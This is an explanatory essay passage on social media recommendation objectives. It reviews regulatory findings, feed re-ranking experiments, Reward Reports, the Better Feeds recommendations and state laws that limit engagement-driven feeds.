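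TikTok relies more on user choice, saying that no single rule about screen time suits everybody and that it gives people tools to manage their own. It automatically sets a daily limit of one hour for users aged 13 to 17, and parents can restrict an account through its Family Pairing feature. Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reported the Commission's reply that teenagers can easily dismiss the warnings and that parents need time and skill to set up the controls. An adult who enjoys a long evening on TikTok could still reasonably object to compulsory breaks.

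The November findings are more damaging to this defence because, if viewing time outweighs the "not interested" button, people who used the button didn't get what they chose. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Researchers could test TikTok's claim by running new accounts, tapping the button on one kind of video and counting how many more videos of that kind appear.

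### What a verdict proves about the science

The Los Angeles jury decided one woman's case. Civil juries usually decide whether something is more likely than not, and in California only nine of twelve jurors need to agree. Scientists normally want stronger evidence, and they ask how a feed affects teenagers in general. KGM may have been unusually vulnerable, so the verdict could be right about her but a poor guide to how feeds affect other people.

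Studies of the average teenager can miss serious harm to a small share of them. Suppose an app lowers the well-being of one teenager in 100 by 20 points on some scale and raises everyone else's by 0.2 points. The average change is almost zero, so a survey would probably find no effect. But in a country with five million teenage users, 50,000 of them would be much worse off. A company therefore can't refute a particular user's claim just by citing a study that found no average effect.

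The other two cases are weaker evidence about health than their headlines suggest. The first New Mexico jury decided whether Meta had misled people. Judge Biedscheid did find that the apps harmed children, but he did so after three weeks of testimony, by choosing between the experts each side had hired. If the Commission confirms its findings, they would establish that TikTok failed to study and reduce a foreseeable risk, but the size of the effect on its users would remain uncertain.

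Operators are best placed to reduce this uncertainty. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had kept about 10% of its users from getting changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the changes would have helped him. Companies keep such control groups to compare people with and without a new feature, and this can measure the feature's effects far better than a court trial can. TikTok also had a possible remedy and chose which users would not receive it.

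## Experiments that change the ranking and leave the platform's ownership alone

Researchers can also use control groups like TikTok's to help decide between the two accounts of what is wrong with feeds. If the ranking objective causes a harm, a different ranking should reduce it even while the same owner keeps selling ads. Changing the ranking alone should achieve little if the business model is the whole explanation.

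The prediction about business models is a little too simple, because critics usually claim that the company would reject a better ranking for costing money, not that the ranking wouldn't work. A useful experiment therefore has to measure both how much people use the service and how much harm it does. If a new ranking reduces the harm and people use the service as much as before, the old one looks like a specification error, since the operator could have reduced the harm without losing any use. If harm and use both fall, the operator probably has a conflict of interest. If no ranking changes the amount of harm, the cause may lie somewhere else.

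In *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), an essay from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Michael Bernstein and twelve other researchers wrote that companies had already added surveys and other signals to their engagement formulas, but that these mostly concerned the individual user. Companies hadn't ranked posts directly for social aims, such as less hostility between political parties, so the researchers expected to find rankings that did better on several aims at once. They thought feeds might be suffering from "a failure of imagination more so than any political impasse". This is a clear statement of the technical account that the critics dispute, and several of the researchers went on to test it.

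### Facebook and Instagram without their usual ranking

Around the 2020 US election, Meta ran a series of experiments with outside academics. In one, adults who had volunteered by accepting an invitation at the top of their feeds saw either the normal ranked feed or the newest posts first for about three months (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and they liked, commented and reshared less. They spent more time on competing platforms, with increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube over the whole study. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts they saw fell by almost half, but the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Timing may partly explain that rise. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) points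 to a temporary Facebook measure that may have been keeping such sources out of the ranked feed.

At the end, the two groups showed no detectable difference in how polarized they were, how much they knew about the election or whether they voted.

Two related trials on Facebook had much the same result. In one, from late September to late December, researchers cut the content people saw from like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. In the other, participants stopped seeing reshared posts. They saw less political news and less material from untrustworthy sources, but they were no less polarized.

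The reshare trial also gives a rough estimate of how much a remedy that Facebook's staff had already proposed would reduce use of the platform. According to Iyer, the control group used Facebook 73% more than the average American user, and the group without reshares used it 64% more. Removing reshares therefore cut their time by about 5% (1.64 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.95). Anna Stepanov had reported in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg wouldn't extend a much milder limit on reshares if it materially reduced interactions. The trial measured time instead of interactions, and these unusually heavy users may not react as others do. Still, if removing every reshare reduces people's time on Facebook by 5%, the milder limit would probably have reduced it by less.

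These trials weaken the claim that engagement ranking was making Americans more hostile to each other in 2020, but they don't show that the ranking objective is unimportant. A chronological feed has its own ranking rule, which favors people who post often, and nobody designed that rule to reduce hostility. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds and could pass on what they found there. And most of what people see on Facebook isn't political. Posts linking to political news made up about 3.9% of what American adults saw, so reordering the feed could affect only a little political content.

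The clearest result is that ranking kept people on the service, and some of those who lost it turned to rivals. Any company therefore has a strong commercial reason to rank posts somehow, but this doesn't show that it has to rank them by engagement alone.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that targeted hostile posts directly, run in the summer of 2024 without X's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed each time they opened X. A language model picked out the political posts and scored each one from 0 to 8, with a point for every sign of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. Posts with four points or more counted as hostile and made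 up about 11% of the average feed.

After three days with no changes, the extension re-ranked feeds for seven days. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts, and people saw 23% more of them. In total, 1,256 people finished the study.

| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
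|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that two points of warmth equals about three years of the long rise in hostility between American parties. The estimate is imprecise. The true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The differences in mood had also disappeared by the final survey. But the two experiments moved people in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if the posts had no effect. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which reports the same effect of about two points and no detectable difference between the parties.

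This is good evidence for part of the technical account. X's owner and advertisers stayed the same, but the order of the posts changed and people became slightly less hostile. The Meta trials may have found no effect because they changed the order of posts or which accounts the posts came from, which affects hostile posts only indirectly.

The evidence that the change would not hurt X is much weaker. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in the control group (16% lower), and reshared 0.46%, against 0.74% (38% lower). Neither difference is statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any real effect would be small. But the study can't distinguish a 16% fall in likes from chance, so a manager who would worry about a 2% fall won't be reassured by it.

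The study also included only people who used X on a computer, belonged to one of the two main parties and had feeds in which at least one post in twenty was about politics or social issues. It took place during a presidential campaign, and nobody checked whether the extra warmth lasted beyond the following day.

### Five rankings over six months

A much longer trial came from Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X together for 9,386 American volunteers between September 2024 and February 2025. They tested five rankings, two they chose themselves and three they found through a competition among researchers. A control group of about 2,700 people kept the platforms' own rankings.

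| Ranking | What the extension did | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
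| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted articles from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

These effects are small compared with a standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores normally spread. Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly about their own. The trial found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

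Under the changed rankings, people spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best available compromise between what is good for society and what is good for business. On X, a gentler feed seems to have kept people slightly longer, which would be expected if X's own ranking contained a specification error. X may also have been ranking posts for some purpose other than keeping people there, given what journalists have reported about its owner. The 22 seconds lost on Facebook is small for one person, but across a billion daily users it would come to about six million hours a day.

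Even on X, the result depended on the ranking. The diverse approval ranking reduced the time people spent there. Time spent is also only a rough guide to income, since the trial didn't measure how many advertisements people saw or clicked.

Users liked the new feeds slightly less. A four-question index of their experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and by 0.068 for the ranking with added news, which had reduced polarization as much as any other. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news is upsetting and that the inserted posts may have displaced posts that people valued.

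This complicates the usual picture of a company opposed to the public, because a feed that makes people slightly less hostile can benefit society while leaving its users slightly less happy with it. An operator that refused to adopt such a feed could say, perhaps sincerely, that it was siding with its users. The conflict isn't inevitable, however, because the ranking that moved insults down reduced polarization without a significant fall in the index.

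Several weaknesses make these numbers uncertain. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the analysis covers only those who kept it for a week and answered a survey, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. About 62% of the participants leaned Democratic. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the same ranking inside an app might have a larger effect.

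Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because politicians and journalists would start writing more constructive posts to get noticed. That could happen, but Facebook's 2018 metric was also meant to promote better conversations, and publishers soon learned which quarrels it promoted. Nobody in this trial had a reason to write posts that would score well on the software that measured compassion. If those scores determined whose posts reached millions of people, some writers would learn to phrase insults in compassionate language.

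### A platform with no owner

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform that carried no advertisements and made no profit for anyone. Its 500 simulated users could post, repost and follow each other. A language model played each user from a short biography based on data from an American election survey. Each timeline held ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from strangers.

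Some familiar problems appeared anyway. About 92% of follows stayed within a political camp. The top 10% of users had at least 75% of the followers, and 10% of the posts got 90% of the reposts. More partisan users also attracted more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposting itself is the cause. People repost what provokes them, and some of their followers begin to follow the original poster, whose later posts then reach more people. If so, the problem can arise without a ranking objective or advertising.

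Larooij and Törnberg's basic model used a simple form of engagement ranking, although they write that the problems arose without a recommendation algorithm. Half of each timeline came from posts that other users had already reposted a lot. They then tested six changes, some of which replaced this popularity rule with another way of choosing strangers' posts. When strangers' posts appeared newest first, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, so the popularity rule had caused much of the inequality. The simulated users still followed their own side, however, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Of the problems in the simulation, division into camps therefore has the best evidence of being independent of ranking.

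Moving up posts that showed empathy and reasoning did the most to reduce partisanship. It raised the share of follows that crossed political lines from about 8% to 13%, and more partisan users lost much of their small advantage. But it concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts.

Like the MusicLab experiment, this result is hard to reconcile with the view that profit causes every fault of social media. It doesn't clear the companies either, because people at real platforms decide whether to offer a repost button and display follower counts. The users were also simulated by a language model, which may exaggerate how faithfully people stick to their party when told which one they support. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that such models are hard to check against reality. When Meta removed reshares for real users, their political attitudes didn't measurably change, though they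 kept the friends and pages they already had.

### A reminder to go to sleep

A well-meant change to a ranking can backfire if everything around it still rewards use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign from spring 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and that they should go to bed. The platform randomly selected 10% of its users and raised the score of these videos for them between one and five in the morning:

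score = usual score + bonus

The bonus stopped as soon as a user received one reminder. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of the selected users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. People were still using the platform more for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the model learned from the reminders. It had been showing some users fewer celebrities than they would have watched. The reminders were videos asking people to leave, but they gave the model new evidence about how to keep those users, and it continued to recommend celebrity videos after the bonus ended. The platform had not changed the weights in its formula, which it sets according to its business goals.

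The mechanism fits the technical account, because a feedback loop apparently defeated the campaign's stated purpose. But the paper's vocabulary illustrates the critics' concern. Luo and colleagues describe the software as correcting its mistaken estimate of users' "true preferences", and they suggest that companies could use similar campaigns to discover hidden tastes. A user who had meant to be asleep by one but was still watching at three might not call that a true preference. The platform earns money from advertisements, virtual gifts and sales commissions, all of which depend on use, so its public aim of getting people to bed conflicted with its income from the start.

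The effect is surprisingly large for one extra video, which only about 18% of the selected users received, so the experiment is worth repeating elsewhere. The experiment measured time on the app but not sleep.

### Whether a better feed pays off later

A company might accept a loss of activity now if people stayed with the service longer. Suppose Feed A holds each user for 60 minutes a day but loses 2% of its users every month, while Feed B holds them for 57 minutes and loses 1%. If each starts with 100 users, their total use looks like this:

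| | Feed A, minutes a day | Feed B, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| After 6 months | 5,315 | 5,366 |
| After 12 months | 4,708 | 5,052 |

Feed B starts 5% behind, overtakes Feed A after about six months and has made up the whole shortfall by the end of the year. A company that relied on a two-week test would choose Feed A and do worse by its own standards. That would be a specification error, which a longer test would reveal. But if both feeds lost users at the same rate, Feed B would stay 5% behind permanently, and the company would have no commercial reason to choose it.

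None of the trials described here measured whether people were still using a service a year later. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the week-long experiment on X was far too short to detect a change in loyalty. Their own trial lasted long enough for people to adjust, and they still found a small loss of time on Facebook and Reddit. This doesn't support the hope that lost time comes back within six months, but it doesn't rule out a later benefit, because someone can spend less time on a service each day and keep using it for more years.

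Companies see some value in signals other than engagement. YouTube has used viewer surveys for years, and Netflix judges its algorithms partly by cancellations. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) found that ranking comments by these qualities also made them seem more interesting to readers. So ranking by quality can improve people's immediate impression of what they read, but this finding doesn't establish whether they would come back more often.

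Facebook's internal records show that ranking changes had mixed effects on use. Removing the weight on angry reactions did not reduce activity, but people opened the app less often when Facebook demoted posts that users considered "bad for the world". A company's published figures don't help much in measuring these effects. In early 2018, Zuckerberg was celebrating a fall in the time people spent on Facebook while the company reported its first ever loss of daily users in the United States and Canada. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent or time spent elsewhere* (2018) asked whether changes to the feed had reduced people's use or whether they had already been leaving, but nobody outside the company could tell without a control group.

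### Who can run the experiments

An operator can answer the question about loyalty by giving some users a different ranking and waiting. Outsiders usually need the operator's permission to do this. *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* (Stray and Hadfield, March 2023) described a promising attempt. Stray and Hadfield had spent two years working with Meta employees, several universities and advocacy groups on a version of Facebook's ranking that would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. They announced the trial without results, and Stray's 2026 paper discusses other experiments with Meta but not this one.

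Needing a platform's permission also affects which questions researchers ask. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the 2020 collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Joshua Tucker, who co-led the outside academics, later wrote with Jenny Allen in *Science* about how hard it is to get access at all. According to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, real-world experiments generally need the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes platforms as increasingly restrictive about collaboration and data.

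Browser extensions let researchers run experiments without the platform's permission, but they are expensive to build and reach only people willing to install them. They also start from the posts the platform has already chosen. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide from the team behind the experiment on X, warns that researchers have less and less access to all the posts a user might have seen. When Piccardi and colleagues wanted to add hostile posts to people's feeds, they had to take them from other participants' feeds. The platform's operator could choose from everything on the platform, so outside trials may underestimate what a different objective could do.

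None of these experiments varied who owned a platform or how it made money, so they can't show how much either matters. They show that a different ranking can modestly reduce hostility under the present owners, but only the operator can change the ranking for everyone. The small drop in time users spent on Facebook gives its managers a commercial reason not to make the change. If X would gain 19 seconds a day from each user, advertising would give it a reason to make the change, so a refusal would need another explanation.

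## Proposals to document the objective and let others contest it

Outsiders can't ask an operator why it rejected a better ranking unless they know what the current one maximizes and what alternatives its staff tried. Several proposals would require operators to document this, and some would let users, regulators or citizen panels contest it. Supporters of these proposals treat a ranking objective both as an engineering specification that staff can state exactly and test, and as a decision that the people affected have a right to question.

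### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers keep a running record of what a system optimizes and why. In reinforcement learning, the "reward" is the number that software tries to maximize, but the proposal covers any system that a company keeps retraining on people's responses, including most feeds. Gilbert and colleagues write that choosing a reward often "amounts to a political decision", because it can reshape the area of life where the system works and put different people at risk.

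Staff have to keep updating the record because a feed's effects change after launch as people outside the software adapt to it. Gilbert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback. Some European parties, for example, told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better under its 2018 metric, a change that staff could not have recorded at launch.

A Reward Report has six parts. The table shows a completed report for the invented feed from the first section, which scores a post by adding the chance of a like to 15 times the chance of a comment. The company and its test results are also invented.

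| Part | What staff record | Entry for the invented feed |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and how to contact them | A company with 2 million users; these weights since March; the feed team's email address |
| Optimization intent | The goal, the measures in the score, other measures that staff watch, and known failures | Goal: get people to write more. Score: likes × 1 + comments × 15. Staff also count how often users report posts, but reports don't affect the score. Known failure: quarrels attract comments |
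| Institutional interface | Who has an interest in the system and how they can contest its decisions | Users, creators and advertisers. Users can hide a post. Nobody outside the company can contest the weights |
| Implementation | How staff built the score, what data they use, and the limits of both | Staff picked the weights by hand after a two-week test |
| Evaluation | Test results, including those for alternatives, and any standards the system must meet | Compared with a comment weight of 1, a weight of 5 raised comments by 6% and reports by 4%. A weight of 15 raised comments by 8% and reports by 20%. No standard for reports |
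| System maintenance | When staff will review the system, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Review every six months, or sooner if comments fall by 5% |

Someone reading only the code would find the number 15. The report also shows that staff had tried 5, and that raising it to 15 added two percentage points to comments and sixteen to reports. Staff would reconsider the weights early if comments fell, but not if reports rose.

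The stated goal helps readers tell a specification error from a conflict of interest. This company wants people to write more, and they do, so a complaint about quarrels is a complaint about the goal. If the company had written that it wanted friends to have pleasant conversations, the extra reports would be evidence that the weights did not serve that goal. The distinction therefore depends heavily on whether the company states its goal honestly. In 2018, Zuckerberg talked publicly about well-being while Facebook's staff were also worried about a decline in activity.

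The designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, helped Gilbert and colleagues prepare a report on it. Its questions included what would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. Gilbert and colleagues use MovieLens as their example of a recommender. University researchers run this film site without advertisements, so the example can't show how candid a company would be about money.

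*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), the policy paper behind the proposal, suggests that trade regulators, standards bodies and campaign groups could read these documents, independent auditors could check them, and people could challenge the design in court. Gilbert and colleagues hope that algorithm designers will become more like civil engineers, whose credentials public authorities certify. Unlike a platform that profits from a harmful recommender, however, a client who pays for a bridge seldom profits from its collapse. They also recommend outside oversight for "safety-critical" uses, which would cover a social media feed only if someone classified it as one.

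Critics can object that a company may document its objective thoroughly without changing it. Facebook's staff wrote down how they had chosen the 2018 weights, including the surveys and experiments behind them, and its researchers added warnings in later memos. But no one outside the company had both access to these documents and the power to object. A public report would give outsiders something to read. In a negligence case, an entry such as "quarrels attract comments" would help to show that the company knew this, which gives its lawyers a good reason to keep the entry vague.

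### Long-term value and year-long tests

In March 2025, 16 specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, made more detailed recommendations. The group included Arvind Narayanan, Jonathan Stray and several people with industry experience. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025) blames the shortage of better feeds mainly on "misaligned incentives" between the designers of recommenders and the public, and less on technical obstacles. It uses "misaligned", the alignment researchers' word, to make the critics' argument that the problem lies largely in business choices.

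They want feeds to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people want for themselves when they stop to think about it. A company could learn this from users' settings, surveys or predicted survey answers. A service is probably failing if many users regret the time they spend on it or feel they have lost control.

Moehring and colleagues' most original demand is that companies publish the targets they set for the teams that run recommenders. Technology companies commonly give each team a goal and a few numerical targets, and may tie pay to them. If a team earned its bonus only by increasing the number of comments, outsiders would learn more about the company's aim from that than from most mission statements. They admit that a company could easily publish one set of targets and judge its staff by another, so they want an independent auditor to check.

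Moehring and colleagues also want companies to publish ranking weights, which hardly any do. When they examined the disclosures that EU law requires, only TikTok and Snap said anything about relative weights, and both gave the most weight to engagement. Because raw numbers are hard to interpret and companies may call them trade secrets, they would accept a list that sorts the weights into four groups by size. Such a list could hide large changes. Suppose a feed has eight weights, so each group contains two. If comments already have the largest weight, the company could raise it from 15 to 150 without changing the published list. Facebook's cut in the weight on live video from 600 to 60 might not have shown up either.

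The other main recommendation is a long test. A company would keep some users on its current design for at least 12 months while everyone else received its changes. It would then publish how many people in each group still used the service, how satisfied they were and how they scored on measures such as well-being. This could show whether a feed that people spend less time on at first keeps more users later. Long tests are practical, since Twitter kept some users on an unpersonalized feed for years and Meta kept some without advertisements.

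A dishonest company could neglect the software that serves the comparison group, making its new feed look better than it is. Moehring and colleagues recognize this and want auditors to inspect both versions. Even an honest test compares this year's feed only with last year's, so it will find no difference if both keep one teenager in ten awake past midnight.

Such tests can also leave people without protection. TikTok, for example, withheld safety changes from about 10% of its users. Moehring and colleagues would let companies release a change to everyone if it is meant to prevent direct and immediate harm and doesn't raise engagement or revenue.

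Long-term user value also leaves out people who don't use the service. In the six-month trial, the ranking with added news reduced polarization, but users liked it slightly less, so an operator guided only by long-term user value would have no reason to adopt one like it.

### What legislatures have adopted

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) gives American states a text to copy. Moehring and colleagues had recommended that feeds in the United States serve long-term value by default only for minors, but the bill extends that default to adults. It requires a company to maximize "one or more" measures of long-term value and lets the company choose them, so a company could pick a survey question on which its current feed already does well. The bill also lets a state's attorney general decide whether safety changes can apply to the comparison group.

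Legislators in Illinois and Minnesota introduced bills with the full model in 2026, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines*. As of April, the record for the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) showed only its introduction and an added sponsor, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) was still in committee. An Alabama bill included disclosure and user controls but left out the defaults and long tests, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026). LegiScan's *AL HB171* (2026) lists that bill as dead.

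States have been much keener to restrict feeds for children than to change what feeds maximize:

- **Minnesota:** The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* bans personalized feeds, infinite scroll and autoplay for children aged 15 and under.
- **California:** Governor Gavin Newsom signed a ban on recommended posts and autoplay for users under 16 in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Ban On 'Addictive' Social Media Features* (2026).
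- **New York:** From 25 January 2027, people under 18 see posts only from accounts they have chosen, in a set order, unless a parent agrees to a personalized feed, as Mondaq's *New York Becomes First State To Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* explains.
- **Illinois:** Both chambers passed limits on feeds for minors without a single vote against, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026).

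Perhaps voters can grasp a ban more easily than a duty to maximize the answer to a survey question.

The law in force that comes closest to the recommendations in "Better Feeds" is the Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024), which predates them and took effect on 1 July 2025. Its disclosure rules, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), require a company to explain how much weight its ranking gives to quality and to users' stated preferences. The company must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and report how each version affected users' viewing of content that they considered good or bad, that went against their stated preferences, or that broke the platform's rules.

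This would be useful evidence, but companies don't have to report what a change did to revenue or total use, or why they rejected it. If Facebook had tested a limit on reshares under this law, the public might have learned that the limit reduced bad content, but not that managers refused to accept a material loss of interactions.

Companies can also challenge disclosure laws as forced speech. Moehring and colleagues describe a case in which a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms disclose their policies on subjects such as hate speech. A duty to publish weights is different, but a company could make a similar argument.

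Restrictions on the feeds themselves have done somewhat better. In August 2026 a judge refused to block an earlier California law on minors' feeds, describing a personalized feed as a "mirror" of the user's interests rather than speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in the same dispute that the law violates teenagers' own right to receive recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). The judge's reasoning could be awkward for supporters of better feeds, because ranking posts by quality involves more of the operator's own judgement than reflecting the user's interests does. A state might therefore find it easier to restrict an engagement feed than to order a company to build a thoughtful one.

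### Letting citizens choose the goal

Another proposal would have people chosen by lottery, as jurors are, set the goal instead of the company. Aviv Ovadya, one of the specialists behind "Better Feeds", argued in *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021) that platforms should hand some contentious decisions to such panels. Moehring and colleagues mention a milder version, in which a small group of users considers in depth what a feed should aim for and the company applies their answer to everyone.

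Panel members would hear from engineers, researchers and users over several days, then discuss the evidence and vote. They could look at the invented company's test results and decide whether a few more comments were worth so many more reports. If they thought not, staff could go back to a weight of 5. The panel couldn't sensibly debate finer differences, such as whether a comment is worth 14 likes or 15.

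If a panel agreed only on a principle, such as that reports should count against a post, the company could still choose how much they count. In the first section's example, Post A scores 0.25, while Post B scores 0.64 and has a 1% chance of drawing a report. A weight of −30 on reports lowers B's score to 0.34, so B still comes first. The company would have followed the panel's advice without changing what this user sees. A moves ahead only if the weight goes beyond −39, so the panel would need to specify a result and meet again to check it.

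The best-known trials have dealt with questions other than the goals of a feed. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University gathered more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. These trials suggest that large groups of ordinary people can discuss such subjects usefully, but in both cases the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers.

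Facebook's history shows how little consultation may change. From 2009 it let users vote on its policies, but a result was binding only if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 nearly 670,000 people voted, and about 88% opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. The voters made up less than 0.1% of users, so Facebook went ahead with the changes. A randomly chosen panel can work without a high turnout, but someone other than the company has to put its decision into effect.

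### Who could force a change, and what it would cost

Nobody can enforce a voluntary Reward Report. Under the model bill, a state attorney general could sue a company that hid its weights or targets, and each user could claim at least $5,000 per violation. If a violation affected a million users in one state, the company could face claims of $5 billion. A court could also order the company to comply, but the company would still choose which measure to maximize. New York's attorney general can make a company show minors a plain list of posts from accounts they follow, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Of these authorities, only the European Commission, in its provisional findings on TikTok, has told an operator which signal it wants removed from a ranking.

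Writing reports and paying auditors would cost a large company very little. The long tests would cost more, a lot for an experiment but still a small share of the company's revenue. If a company the size of Meta kept 1% of its users on an old design that earned 5% less from each of them, it would lose 0.05% of its revenue, or about $82 million a year at Meta's 2024 level.

Changing the objective is more expensive than documenting it. Stray, who helped write "Better Feeds", says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* that ranking by engagement helps keep users over the long term. "That's why companies do it," he says. He also thinks people who return to a service for years are probably getting something from it. So a company that stopped using engagement altogether might lose users as well as time spent on its service, and some of those users would be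 worse off. Adding other signals would probably cost less. In *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them*, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compares feeds to cars and notes that the safest choices aren't always the most profitable. When they aren't, publishing the objective may embarrass the company, but it won't make the safer choice more profitable.

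### A successor still has to choose the weights

Critics who think such proposals leave the operator with too much power may prefer to break up the company or ban the advertising that pays for its feed. The Federal Trade Commission sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp but lost in 2025. If it had won, Instagram's new owner would have inherited a ranking formula and had to decide what to do with it. No option would have been neutral, since even showing the newest posts first favours whoever posts most often. The new owner would still have had to measure the effects of its choice.

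Minnesota's new law bans personalized feeds for children aged 15 and under. It also bans targeted advertisements for them, which makes their attention less valuable to a company. But a company could still show every 14-year-old the same list of popular posts, with ordinary advertisements, and someone would have to decide whether "popular" meant views, likes or comments. New York's restrictions cover who may see a personalized feed, not what the feed maximizes, so when a parent agrees to one, the company still chooses its objective.

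Supporters of structural remedies can accept all this and reply that ownership and income affect which weights an operator wants. That is a good argument for changing the incentive, but it depends on a prediction about how the new operators will behave. Two companies split from one might compete harder for the same teenagers' time in the evening. A legislature that broke up a platform or banned its advertising would need to see the new operators' targets and test results to find out whether their users were sleeping better.
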